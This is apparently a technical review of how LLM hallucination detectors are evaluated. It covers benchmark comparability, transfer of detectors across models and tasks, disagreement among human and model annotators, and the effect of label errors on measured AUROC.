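To be comparable, detectors have to score the same outputs with the same labels, and sharing a dataset name doesn't guarantee this. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 with Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA in the CES benchmark, while perplexity had 0.91 with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA in OpenHalDet. But an example prompt in the CES paper puts a passage of text before the TriviaQA question, whereas OpenHalDet treats TriviaQA as open-ended questions. The gap may therefore be due more to the different tasks than to the different detectors.

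Any choice that uses labels should be made before the final test, including the formula, the direction of the score, the threshold and the training of a classifier. One simple way is to build the reference distribution or train the detector on one set of outputs, make the remaining choices on a second, and calculate the AUROC on a third. The comparison should also report how many labels each detector used, since 300 labelled answers can cost more than a few extra model calls.

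A length baseline is a detector that only counts the tokens in an answer. In the CES benchmark it had a median AUROC of 0.56, and in 11 of the 80 cells it beat all the other detectors that use a single answer and no further model calls. Mittal and Mittal cite a study by Janiak and colleagues, which found that simple length rules can rival complex detectors when the labels come from word overlap. Neither OpenHalDet nor the audit includes a length baseline, so length may account for part of the AUROC of some of their detectors.

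Every cell in a comparison table needs a confidence interval, and so does the difference between two detectors. Two detectors can differ even when their intervals overlap, although Mittal and Mittal treat overlap as a tie. Since the detectors score the same answers, one can draw a random sample of those answers, calculate both AUROCs on it, record the difference and repeat many times. If nearly all the differences have the same sign, one detector is probably better on that task.

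Li and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling only the test answers, so the intervals do not include variation from generating new answers, retraining the detectors or using another judge.

A detector's average AUROC should appear next to its worst result. SAPLMA and MIND both averaged about 0.75 across OpenHalDet's four main models, but their lowest AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.50, respectively, both on HumanEval with Qwen3-14B. These low scores would matter to someone checking code, although there were so few test answers that the difference between the two detectors could easily be chance. Someone with a single task should look at the results for that task and a similar model, and give the overall average little weight.

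## Detectors trained on one model or task and used on another

The best detectors in OpenHalDet had trained on labelled answers from the same model and dataset on which Li and colleagues then tested them. In practice, someone may have labels for last year's model but not this year's, or for summaries but not for code. The setting can change in three ways:

- **New model.** A different language model writes the answers.
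- **New task.** The same model moves from summaries to code, for example, or from one set of questions to another.
- **New kind of error.** A detector that learned from errors inserted on purpose has to find errors that arise by themselves.

Several of these often change at once, and the labelling rule may change with them.

### When the task gives away the label

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 answers by six models. Human annotators had checked each answer against its source. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured JSON data (known as data-to-text).

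Models hallucinate much more on data-to-text than on question answering or summarization. The paper's figures for Llama-2-7B imply that 123 of the 150 test answers for data-to-text were hallucinated, compared with 52 of 150 for question answering and 51 of 150 for summarization. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a "naïve classifier" that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and flags 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12%). Its AUROC is 0.71, because the AUROC of a detector that gives only two scores is the average of its detection rate and the share of faithful answers it leaves unflagged.

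That was about as good as the real detectors. SAPLMA scored 0.70 and SEP 0.71. ReDeEP, which compares how much a model draws on the source with how much it draws on its own memory, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version. Within single tasks, the first version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Most of its overall score therefore came from telling the tasks apart. This is easy from hidden states, where a linear probe recognised the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.

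Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on one task and tested them on another. These are the AUROCs for SAPLMA:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on data-to-text | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Data-to-text | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Summaries | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA was barely better than chance on the task it was trained on, so its accuracy could not fall much on other tasks. When trained on summaries, it did better on data-to-text than on summaries.

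The paper's own probes seem to show a clearer collapse. One of them used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler components. After training on questions, it scored 0.71 on them but exactly 0.50 on both other tasks. However, these figures appear to come from yes-or-no verdicts at a single threshold, not from how well the scores ranked the answers. In the paper's main results, this probe caught 41 of 52 hallucinated answers to questions and flagged 36 of 98 faithful ones. Averaging the share of hallucinated answers it caught and the share of faithful answers it left unflagged gives the published 0.711. On the new tasks it flagged every answer, which gives 0.50 by this calculation however well the scores ranked the answers. Some of the collapse may therefore come from a bad threshold, which a small set of new labels could fix.

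The probes also did badly on a new dataset. On SQuAD, where models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, a linear probe scored 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. The labelling rule changed too, because a judge labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. Even ReDeEP, which has settings to tune rather than a classifier to train, fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on a third dataset, Dolly, when it used settings tuned for RAGTruth.

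Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for one detector for all hallucinations and instead target narrow, clearly defined errors. They suggest, for example, checking whether a model has information about the person or thing it is asked about, or finding the mechanism by which it switches between the source and its memory. They also recommend comparing every detector with naïve classifiers and linear probes, tuning on one dataset and testing on another, and checking that the detector handles negation correctly. SAPLMA's accuracy had fallen to chance when Levinstein and Herrmann negated the test sentences.

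### A new model is not the same problem as a new task

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested the two changes separately, using eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven benchmarks. To test new models, they trained detectors on two families and tested them on the third. To test new tasks, they kept the model the same, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. These are the average AUROCs:

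| Detector | New model family | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier trained detectors, including SAPLMA and SEP | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| InterrogateLLM, the best detector without training | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Some of what the earlier detectors learned carried over to new benchmarks, but almost none of it carried over to new models, probably because each model arranges its hidden states differently. The hundredth number in a Llama hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth number in a Qwen hidden state, so the weights of a probe trained on one model are meaningless in the other.

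CHORD is designed to avoid this by learning from relations within the hidden states. It cuts the states into blocks and builds a graph with a node for each combination of layer, token and block. A neural network then learns from the nodes' contents, their similarity and the distance between them. During training, CHORD repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favours changes that also improve detection on that model. Removing the relational part of the network lowered the AUROC on new families from 0.80 to 0.71, and removing the hold-out step lowered it to 0.73.

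CHORD needs access to the new model's internals, but not labels for its answers. Deng and colleagues also caution that they did not test a new model and a new benchmark together. In their preliminary experiments, the source and target models answered the same questions, so a detector could do better by learning which questions are hard. Testing the new model on new questions would rule this out.

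Token probabilities should be easier to transfer than hidden states, because a probability of 0.9 has the same meaning in every model. Goldshtein and colleagues trained a detector on token probabilities and token identities. Across three open models, it beat the new model's own confidence in 17 of 18 transfers between models on the same dataset. It transferred less well between datasets. Transfers to or from one called NQ-WC averaged 0.53, or 0.51 when the model changed too.

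*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar difference. Its detector's AUROC on answers from a model left out of training averaged 0.81 over six models, compared with 0.84 when training included the model. GPT-4 was the hardest, at 0.78. Transfer between datasets depended on the direction. Training on PsiloQA and testing on RAGTruth gave 0.74, and the reverse gave 0.63, although RAGTruth has three times as many training examples. The paper attributes this to PsiloQA having about three times as many hallucinated tokens to learn from.

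A high score on the training dataset does not predict good transfer. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B was trained on the artificial part of PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. It scored 0.95 on that dataset but 0.47 on the medical exam questions of MedQA. A detector trained on MedQA scored 0.66 on MedQA and 0.77 on the artificial PubMedQA questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one domain did not transfer to others.

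### From maths to code

A detector that reads only text avoids incompatible hidden states. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TokenHD, which is trained to mark the wrong parts of an answer. GPT-4o-mini solved maths problems, and four other models pointed out the errors. Each token's score was a weighted average of their judgements, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned to predict these scores.

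They tested the largest detector on other models and on code, then retrained it with extra data: maths answers by Gemini-2.0-Flash, and code by both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives F1 over the tokens of answers that contain errors. The two code figures are for the benchmarks CodeElo and LiveCodeBench-Lite:

| Answers tested | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's maths | Trained on the wider mix |
|---|---|---|
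| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 0.49 and 0.41 | 0.74 and 0.70 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, maths | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, code | 0.22 and 0.28 | 0.68 and 0.57 |

F1 depends partly on how common errors are, so the rows are not directly comparable, and comparing the columns is safer. For code, the original detector clearly lacked relevant training. But some of the improvement came from flagging more tokens. In GPT-4o-mini's correct code answers, the share of tokens wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to between 5% and 6%.

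Training the detector on Gemini's maths answers hardly changed its F1 on them, so unfamiliarity with Gemini's style alone does not explain the result. Gemini's errors may be rarer or harder to locate. Min and colleagues found that the original detector held up well on maths answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, so performance does not always drop on a new model.

### Reading the answer through another model

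TokenHD's accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answer, even though TokenHD needs no access to that model. The same could be true of proxy detectors, which run the finished answer through a separate open model and examine its hidden states and attention.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tried seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters as readers. Each read the source, the question and the answer. A classifier then used 18 kinds of measurement. The most important was how much each attention head attended to the source. Another was the output of HHEM, an existing model that checks whether a source supports a text, so the detectors did not rely on the reader alone. The researchers trained the main version on data from five datasets, including RAGTruth, and a specialist version on RAGTruth only.

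The best version for each reader had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues compare this with 0.73 for ReDeEP, but the ReDeEP figure covers only Llama-2-7B's answers, while theirs covers answers from all six models. Pooling the models makes the test easier because they hallucinate at very different rates. On data-to-text, for example, annotators marked hallucinations in 28% of GPT-4's answers and 95% of Llama-2-13B's.

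The rates that Dubanowska and colleagues list for each model and task allow an estimate of this effect. A rule that used only the model and task behind each answer would have an AUROC of about 0.84 if every combination had the same number of answers. This rule would match the best proxy detector without checking any answer against its source. The proxy detectors may not have used this shortcut, since they would have had to identify the model from its text, but the pooled AUROC cannot rule it out.

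Singh and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85 for each of six generating models, but the processed data did not record which model wrote each answer. They state in their limitations that they used "synthetic groupings" of 377 answers. The rows labelled GPT-4 and Llama-2 are therefore not separate results for those models, and the paper's claim that its detectors are free of bias towards particular generators remains untested. All six models also contributed to the training data, so none was new to the detectors.

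LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten sets of claims to check against sources, is a better test because the detectors had not trained on it. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.73 and 0.77, still far above chance. Between six and nine of the measurements had the opposite relationship to hallucination on the new data. Singh and colleagues attribute this to length, since they had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. For example, word overlap with the source falls when the source is longer, whether or not the answer is faithful.

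### Inserted errors and real ones

Real errors can be rare and expensive to label, so some researchers create artificial ones. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for peer reviews of scientific papers. They define a hallucination as a claim in a review that the paper does not support or that is wrong about the paper. They collected 38,063 reviews from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and used Qwen3-32B to rewrite sentences to contain one of 205 types of error, such as a changed citation year. They then fine-tuned models to tell the altered reviews from the originals.

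To test the result on natural errors, two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews and found 20 with hallucinations. The detectors in the first row had trained only on altered ICLR reviews, and the others had no special training:

| Detector | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 (22.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 20 | 337 (29.5%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 (33.0%) |
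| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 (0.3%) |

The fine-tuned detector would reduce the number of reviews an editor has to check from 1,161 to 272, of which about one in 14 would contain an error. It caught all 20 errors the experts found, but with so few errors, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. The experts may also have missed subtle errors, and reviews containing only those would have been counted as faithful.

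Fine-tuning helped much less on real errors than on inserted ones. It raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of faithful reviews left unflagged) from 0.63 to 0.86 for inserted errors in NeurIPS reviews, but only from 0.83 to 0.89 for real errors. The model already scored higher on real errors before fine-tuning, which left less room for improvement. But the difference would also arise if the detector had partly learned to recognise the rewriting used to insert errors.

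The false alarm rate was also higher on real reviews, at 22% compared with about 13% on the unaltered reviews in the NeurIPS test set. The test set may have been unusually clean, because Lin and colleagues kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, the summary written for the final decision. They also found that the detector flagged reviewers who were only quoting exaggerated claims from the paper.

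### What has the detector learned?

A detector can do well on familiar data because it recognises errors, because it recognises the style of a task where errors are common, or because it recognises the habits of a model that makes many. The three can give the same AUROC on the original test set, but they predict different results elsewhere:

| What it learned | New model, same task | Same model, new task | Correct answers in a style linked to errors |
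|---|---|---|---|
| The error | Works | Works if the errors are similar | Does not flag them |
| The task's style | Works while that style still goes with errors | Fails | Flags them |
| The model's habits | Fails | May work | Flags them |

When a probe fails on a new model, the cause is unclear, because the probe may have learned about errors in a form that only the original model's hidden states share. The last column is therefore the most useful control. It includes correct and incorrect answers from every model and task in equal proportions, so style no longer predicts the label. Calculating a separate AUROC for each pairing of model and task has much the same effect. Neither the model nor the task can then help rank the answers, so the naïve classifier's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

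To separate the effects of model and task, the experiment should leave out one model, then one task, then both, with new questions each time. It should also run the same tests on a detector trained with labels from the new setting. If that detector also scores badly, as happened with Gemini's maths answers, the new setting is probably just harder.

Lin and colleagues tested whether their detector had learned Qwen's writing habits by having Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B insert the errors in new test sets. On NeurIPS reviews, F1 was 0.90 with Qwen's errors, 0.88 with Mistral's and 0.92 with Llama's. This makes it unlikely that the detector relied on quirks of Qwen, but all three language models may leave similar traces when they edit human text. A stricter test would include sentences that a model had rewritten without changing their meaning, and count any flags on them as false alarms.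 The HalluPeer pipeline already produces some of these sentences, since it checks every rewrite and discards those that keep the original meaning.

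## How often reference judgements disagree, and why

Every AUROC depends on reference labels, yet two competent oracles can label the same output differently. There are four possible reasons:

- They apply different definitions. One asks whether an answer is true, and the other whether a source supports it.
- They read the same definition differently. If a document gives a figure as 1000.3 and a summary rounds it to 1000, one annotator may accept the rounding and another may not.
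- One of them makes a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong date in a long answer.
- The matter has no settled answer. Two doctors who know the same evidence can disagree about whether a piece of advice is wrong.

Raw agreement, the share of outputs that two annotators label the same way, is a poor measure when one label is rare. If each annotator labels 95% of outputs faithful, they would agree on 90.5% of outputs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If these annotators agreed on 95% of outputs, kappa would be only 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that allows for more than two annotators.

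### Word overlap and human labels

Benchmarks often label an answer by comparing it with a short gold answer, which can confuse whether the answer is true with whether the gold answer supports it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* measures how much this confusion affects the labels.

Two people who labelled the same 300 answers for truth agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Similarity measures and judge models agreed considerably less with the human labels. Most judge models agreed better with those labels, and wrongly flagged fewer answers, when the prompt asked whether an answer was true instead of whether the gold answer supported it. Some of their apparent errors were therefore correct judgements of support that were counted as wrong because the human labels recorded truth.

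ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, is a cruder way to compare an answer with a gold answer. The ROUGE-L version looks for the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, and benchmarks often count a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues tested this rule in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), along with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three annotators labelled 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open, with a kappa of 0.80 among themselves. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and agreement:

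| | Judge | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 130 | 24 | 100 |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.72 | 0.14 |

ROUGE would probably look better on an ordinary sample, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, and one of the two had to be wrong on each of those answers.

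The cut-off also contributes to the disagreement. Without a cut-off, ROUGE scores separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for Mistral, better than the four other measures in the comparison. But Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct, because the extra words reduce the proportion of the answer that matches the reference.

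Changing from ROUGE labels to the judge's labels lowered the AUROC of many detectors. These are averages over three question sets. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the hidden states span:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
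| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy was the best detector for both models under the judge's labels, but for neither under ROUGE. The largest fall in score was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score, but it is 31% of the original score.

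Length probably explains much of the inflation. EigenScore and effective rank both correlate strongly and positively with answer length (0.76 to 0.89), so they agree with any labels that penalise long answers. When the prompt included five example answers, the gap for effective rank with Llama shrank from 0.127 to 0.029, perhaps because the model imitated the format of the gold answers.

The link between length and hallucination is only partly an artefact of ROUGE. When the judge supplied the labels and the prompt included example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

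### Two judges with the same instructions

Changing the judge matters much less if the definition stays the same. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, labelled answers with GPT-5 mini, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 3,600 of them by the same criterion. The two judges agreed on 94.1%, with an average kappa of 0.86. Measured against Claude's labels, the average AUROC of each of the seven detectors fell by 0.013 to 0.024. Part of this fall may be because the detectors were trained on GPT-5 mini's labels.

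The judges differed most on BioASQ's biomedical questions, mainly over partly correct lists. Sonnet accepted more of these lists, and the detectors' scores fell by 0.04 to 0.06 on BioASQ. The instructions allowed both readings, so neither judge was necessarily wrong.

Fujikawa and Sato compared GPT-5 mini's judgements with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The two agreed on 95.3% of the answers. GPT-5 mini marked 83 correct answers as wrong and 4 wrong answers as correct.

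The check leaves out some of the hardest cases. Fujikawa and Sato discarded 147 of their initial 2,000 answers because the judge first marked them as hallucinated but accepted them when it checked them again using its own knowledge. If people had labelled all 147 correct, the judge's first verdicts would have matched the human labels on 88.3% of all 2,000.

The same rule removed about 3% of the TriviaQA answers in the main experiments, but between 18% and 25% of the SQuAD answers. SQuAD's questions are based on particular passages, which the models in this experiment did not see. An answer can therefore be true but differ from the gold answer, which would explain why the judge's verdicts changed so often. Discarding such answers takes them out of the test but leaves open whether they should count as wrong.

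### Keeping the votes

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition in hallucination detection, and its 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or write dictionary definitions. Five annotators compared each output with a reference text and voted on whether the reference supported everything in it. The organisers published both the majority label and the share of annotators who voted "hallucination", which shows how much the annotators disagreed. They ranked entries by accuracy against the majority label and broke ties by how well each entry's probabilities correlated with the vote shares.

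In the "model-agnostic" track, entrants saw only the texts, and the best accuracy was 0.847. In the "model-aware" track, they also learned which model had written each output and could inspect that model, and the best accuracy was 0.813. The tracks used different outputs, so the lower score does not show that access to the model hurt. Most teams ranked similarly in both tracks and seem to have gained little from the access.

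Annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs. A system that guessed on these and got every other output right would have an accuracy of about 0.85, close to the winning score. Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people disagree about what counts.

Vote counts alone cannot show whether annotators disagree because the outputs are ambiguous or because the annotators make mistakes. If every output had a clear answer and each of five annotators independently got 22% of them wrong, the votes would still split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. Mickus and colleagues report no kappa or alpha, but they have some evidence that mistakes are not the explanation. They reviewed 200 annotations by ten people and could reconstruct a sensible reason for every one, although this is a fairly weak test. In one example, the verdict depends on whether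 "cigarette" covers anything a person can smoke or only tobacco.

The annotation instructions may have caused some of the disagreements. They first describe hallucinations as outputs "not supported by the facts", and later as outputs that the reference does not support. An annotator who relied on the first description could reasonably accept a true detail that another annotator rejected because it was missing from the reference.

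### Grey areas and wrong labels

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave annotators separate labels for doubtful cases. "Questionable" meant that the verdict could depend on who was asked. "Benign" meant a clear addition to the source that a reader would accept because it was true or reasonable, like the mention of Neil Armstrong in the Apollo 11 summary. "Unwanted" covered the remaining hallucinations.

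Two or three annotators, most of them specialists, read each of 660 summaries written by ten models. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for the clear labels, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category and "benign" counted as faithful. Both figures were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, which Bao and colleagues attribute to hallucinations that even professionals can miss.

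The treatment of the grey areas changed how the models compared:

| Share of summaries counted as hallucinated | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 39% | 49% |
| Unwanted or questionable | 52% | 62% |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 66% | 84% |

Claude ranked fourth of the ten models by the first count and tied for seventh by the last. All these rates are unusually high because Bao and colleagues selected summaries that existing detectors disagreed on.

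That selection also made the benchmark hard for detectors, and the best one had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84% for o3-mini with a new prompting method. So a model can predict most of the human labels, even on these difficult summaries.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate wrong labels from ambiguous ones in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support. Four models checked every item, and the researchers inspected 344 where a model contradicted the benchmark's label and gave reasoning that three further judges approved. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models. The ambiguous items were mainly of four kinds:

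| Ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The statement gives a full name, but the document gives only part of it |
| Language | 30% | A key word has several meanings |
| Knowledge | 20% | The statement is supported only if the reader knows that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10% | The statement rounds a figure from the document |

Even the researchers found the items hard to judge. The two who inspected each item agreed on only 52.4% of items in the first round, then reviewed many of the conflicts to rule out their own mistakes.

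Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the fact-checking models. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Mislabelled and ambiguous items made up 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks. They had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and did not inspect items where all the models agreed with the label, though those labels could still be wrong.

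### Errors that the annotators missed

Annotators are more likely to make mistakes on long answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to medical questions and split them into short sections. The first annotators agreed on 85% of their paired verdicts, but alpha was only 0.15 because they rarely marked anything as an error. The researchers then sent 834 sections to medical experts and professional fact-checkers, mostly sections where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

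In 70% of the comparisons with a medical expert, the first annotator had accepted a section in which the expert found an error. In under 3%, the annotator had reported an error and the expert found none. Nearly all of the 834 sections had already aroused suspicion, so these are not error rates for ordinary sections, but the annotators clearly missed errors more often than they reported false ones. GPT-5 found many errors that the annotators had missed, but in 21% of the sections it missed errors that experts found.

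When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. Their alpha was only 0.05, because they called almost every section an error and so would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. These disagreements could come from open medical questions, different ideas of what makes advice wrong, or further mistakes.

A second look can also introduce bias. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval, quoting any unsupported words and explaining their verdicts. Both models agreed with the dataset label on 83% of the summaries in QAGS-C and 85% in SummEval. Two of the researchers then judged all 41 conflicts from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. They agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS-C conflicts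 and 83% of those from SummEval.

When both models disagreed with the dataset label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 (87%) in SummEval. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that models can detect subtle errors that human annotators miss.

However, the adjudicators saw the models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced them. The adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged a summary labelled faithful in the dataset, but in only 27 of the 40 where both accepted a summary labelled hallucinated. This difference may arise because a quoted phrase with an explanation is especially persuasive, or because the original annotators missed real errors in the summaries they labelled faithful.

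The tie-break also favoured the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority among the dataset's label, the two models' labels and the adjudicators' own two. When both models' labels differed from the dataset's, the models' label would always win by three to two. This could have affected at most 5 cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval.

Cecil and Freedman used a safer procedure. Their adjudicators assessed each section before reading the comments about suspected errors, and the medical experts then revised their verdicts in a separate step. Comparing the verdicts before and after this step would show how much the comments changed them.

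### Ways to combine verdicts

A majority vote works well when annotators make occasional, independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But voting makes things worse for errors that most people overlook:

| Chance that one annotator notices an error | Majority of three notices it | At least one of three notices it |
|---|---|---|
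| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |

For subtle errors, as in the medical answers, it is better to collect everything that any annotator or model flags and have an adjudicator check it against evidence. The adjudicator should also see a random sample of outputs that nobody flagged. Otherwise, outputs with errors that everyone missed stay in the benchmark labelled as faithful.

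Researchers can add annotators for just the sentences in dispute. In the first round of annotation for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two people labelled each sentence. Two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed weak annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that this model treats disagreement as noise, so a careful annotator who reads the rule differently from the rest could look unreliable.

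When annotators read a rule differently, the simplest remedy is often to make the rule more precise and label the affected outputs again. For instance, a benchmark can specify whether rounding is acceptable or how many items in a list must be right. If annotators use different definitions of hallucination, each definition needs its own set of labels. If three people check whether an output is true and two check whether a source supports it, a vote among them would produce labels that follow neither definition consistently.

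Vote shares suit cases where informed people still disagree after checking the evidence. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which covers subjective tasks such as hate speech detection, recommends preserving the distribution of votes and testing models separately on agreed and disputed items. But a vote share can be misleading if some annotators make mistakes. If only two of five annotators notice a definite error, the share is 0.4 even though the output is wrong. Five votes also give only a rough estimate. Two votes out of five for "hallucination" are compatible with anything from about 12% to 77% of all potential annotators voting that way.

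Anyone who calibrates the entropy score with vote shares must also choose a cut-off, such as one objection in five or three in five.

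## What label disagreement does to measured accuracy and thresholds

Wrong labels in the calibration set can change a detector or its threshold, while those in the evaluation set leave the detector unchanged but alter its reported AUROC. Villani and colleagues tested only calibration label errors and found that these errors barely changed the AUROC of the calibrated entropy score (CES).

Randomly flipping half of the evaluation labels would lower every detector's AUROC to about 0.5. The median AUROC for CES is 0.653, and the median hallucination rate in the benchmark is 27%. At those values, flipping 10% of the labels would lower the AUROC to about 0.61, and flipping 20% would lower it to about 0.58. Villani and colleagues consider judges that are 80% to 90% accurate good enough for calibration, but such judges mislabel 10% to 20% of answers.

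### How random errors lower AUROC

Let a be the share of outputs labelled hallucinated that are really faithful, and b the share of outputs labelled faithful that are really hallucinated, where "really" means according to the stated definition, applied without mistakes. Suppose that mislabelled faithful outputs have the same distribution of detector scores as other faithful outputs, and that the same holds for hallucinations.

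If A is the true AUROC, there are four cases for a random pair of one output labelled hallucinated and one labelled faithful:

| Which labels are right | Share of pairs | Chance that the output labelled hallucinated scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Only the "faithful" label | a(1 − b) | ½, since both outputs are faithful |
| Only the "hallucinated" label | (1 − a)b | ½, since both are hallucinated |
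| Neither | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the results gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − a − b) + (a + b)/2.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives this result in a longer form. Subtracting ½ from both sides simplifies it to measured AUROC − ½ = (A − ½)(1 − a − b). Random label errors therefore shrink a detector's advantage over guessing to 1 − a − b times its true value. If a is 0.15 and b is 0.05, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74.

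### Why rare hallucinations make a judge's errors worse

The formula uses the share of each label that is wrong, which can be very different from the judge's own error rates. In Fujikawa and Sato's comparison with human labels on TruthfulQA, GPT-5 mini marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong and missed 0.46% of the wrong ones. The table shows what would happen to a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 if the judge had the same error rates on other sets of answers:

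| Share of answers really wrong | Wrong answers labelled hallucinated, per 1,000 | Correct answers labelled hallucinated, per 1,000 | Share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong (a) | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 776 | 19 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 47% | 468 | 45 | 9% | 0.77 |
| 27% | 269 | 62 | 19% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 100 | 77 | 43% | 0.67 |
| 4% | 40 | 82 | 67% | 0.60 |

About 47% of the TruthfulQA answers were wrong, and at that rate the judge's errors would have lowered the detector's measured score by only 0.03. If only 4% were wrong, the judge would have many more correct answers to mislabel and far fewer real hallucinations to find. Two thirds of its "hallucinated" labels would then be mistakes, and the same detector would look only slightly better than guessing. This problem would be hard to spot from the judge's overall accuracy, which would fall only from 95% to 92%.

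When hallucinations are rare, missing wrong answers lowers measured AUROC much less than flagging correct ones. If the judge's two error rates were swapped, so that it missed 8.5% of wrong answers and flagged 0.46% of correct ones, the measured AUROC in the last row would be 0.77.

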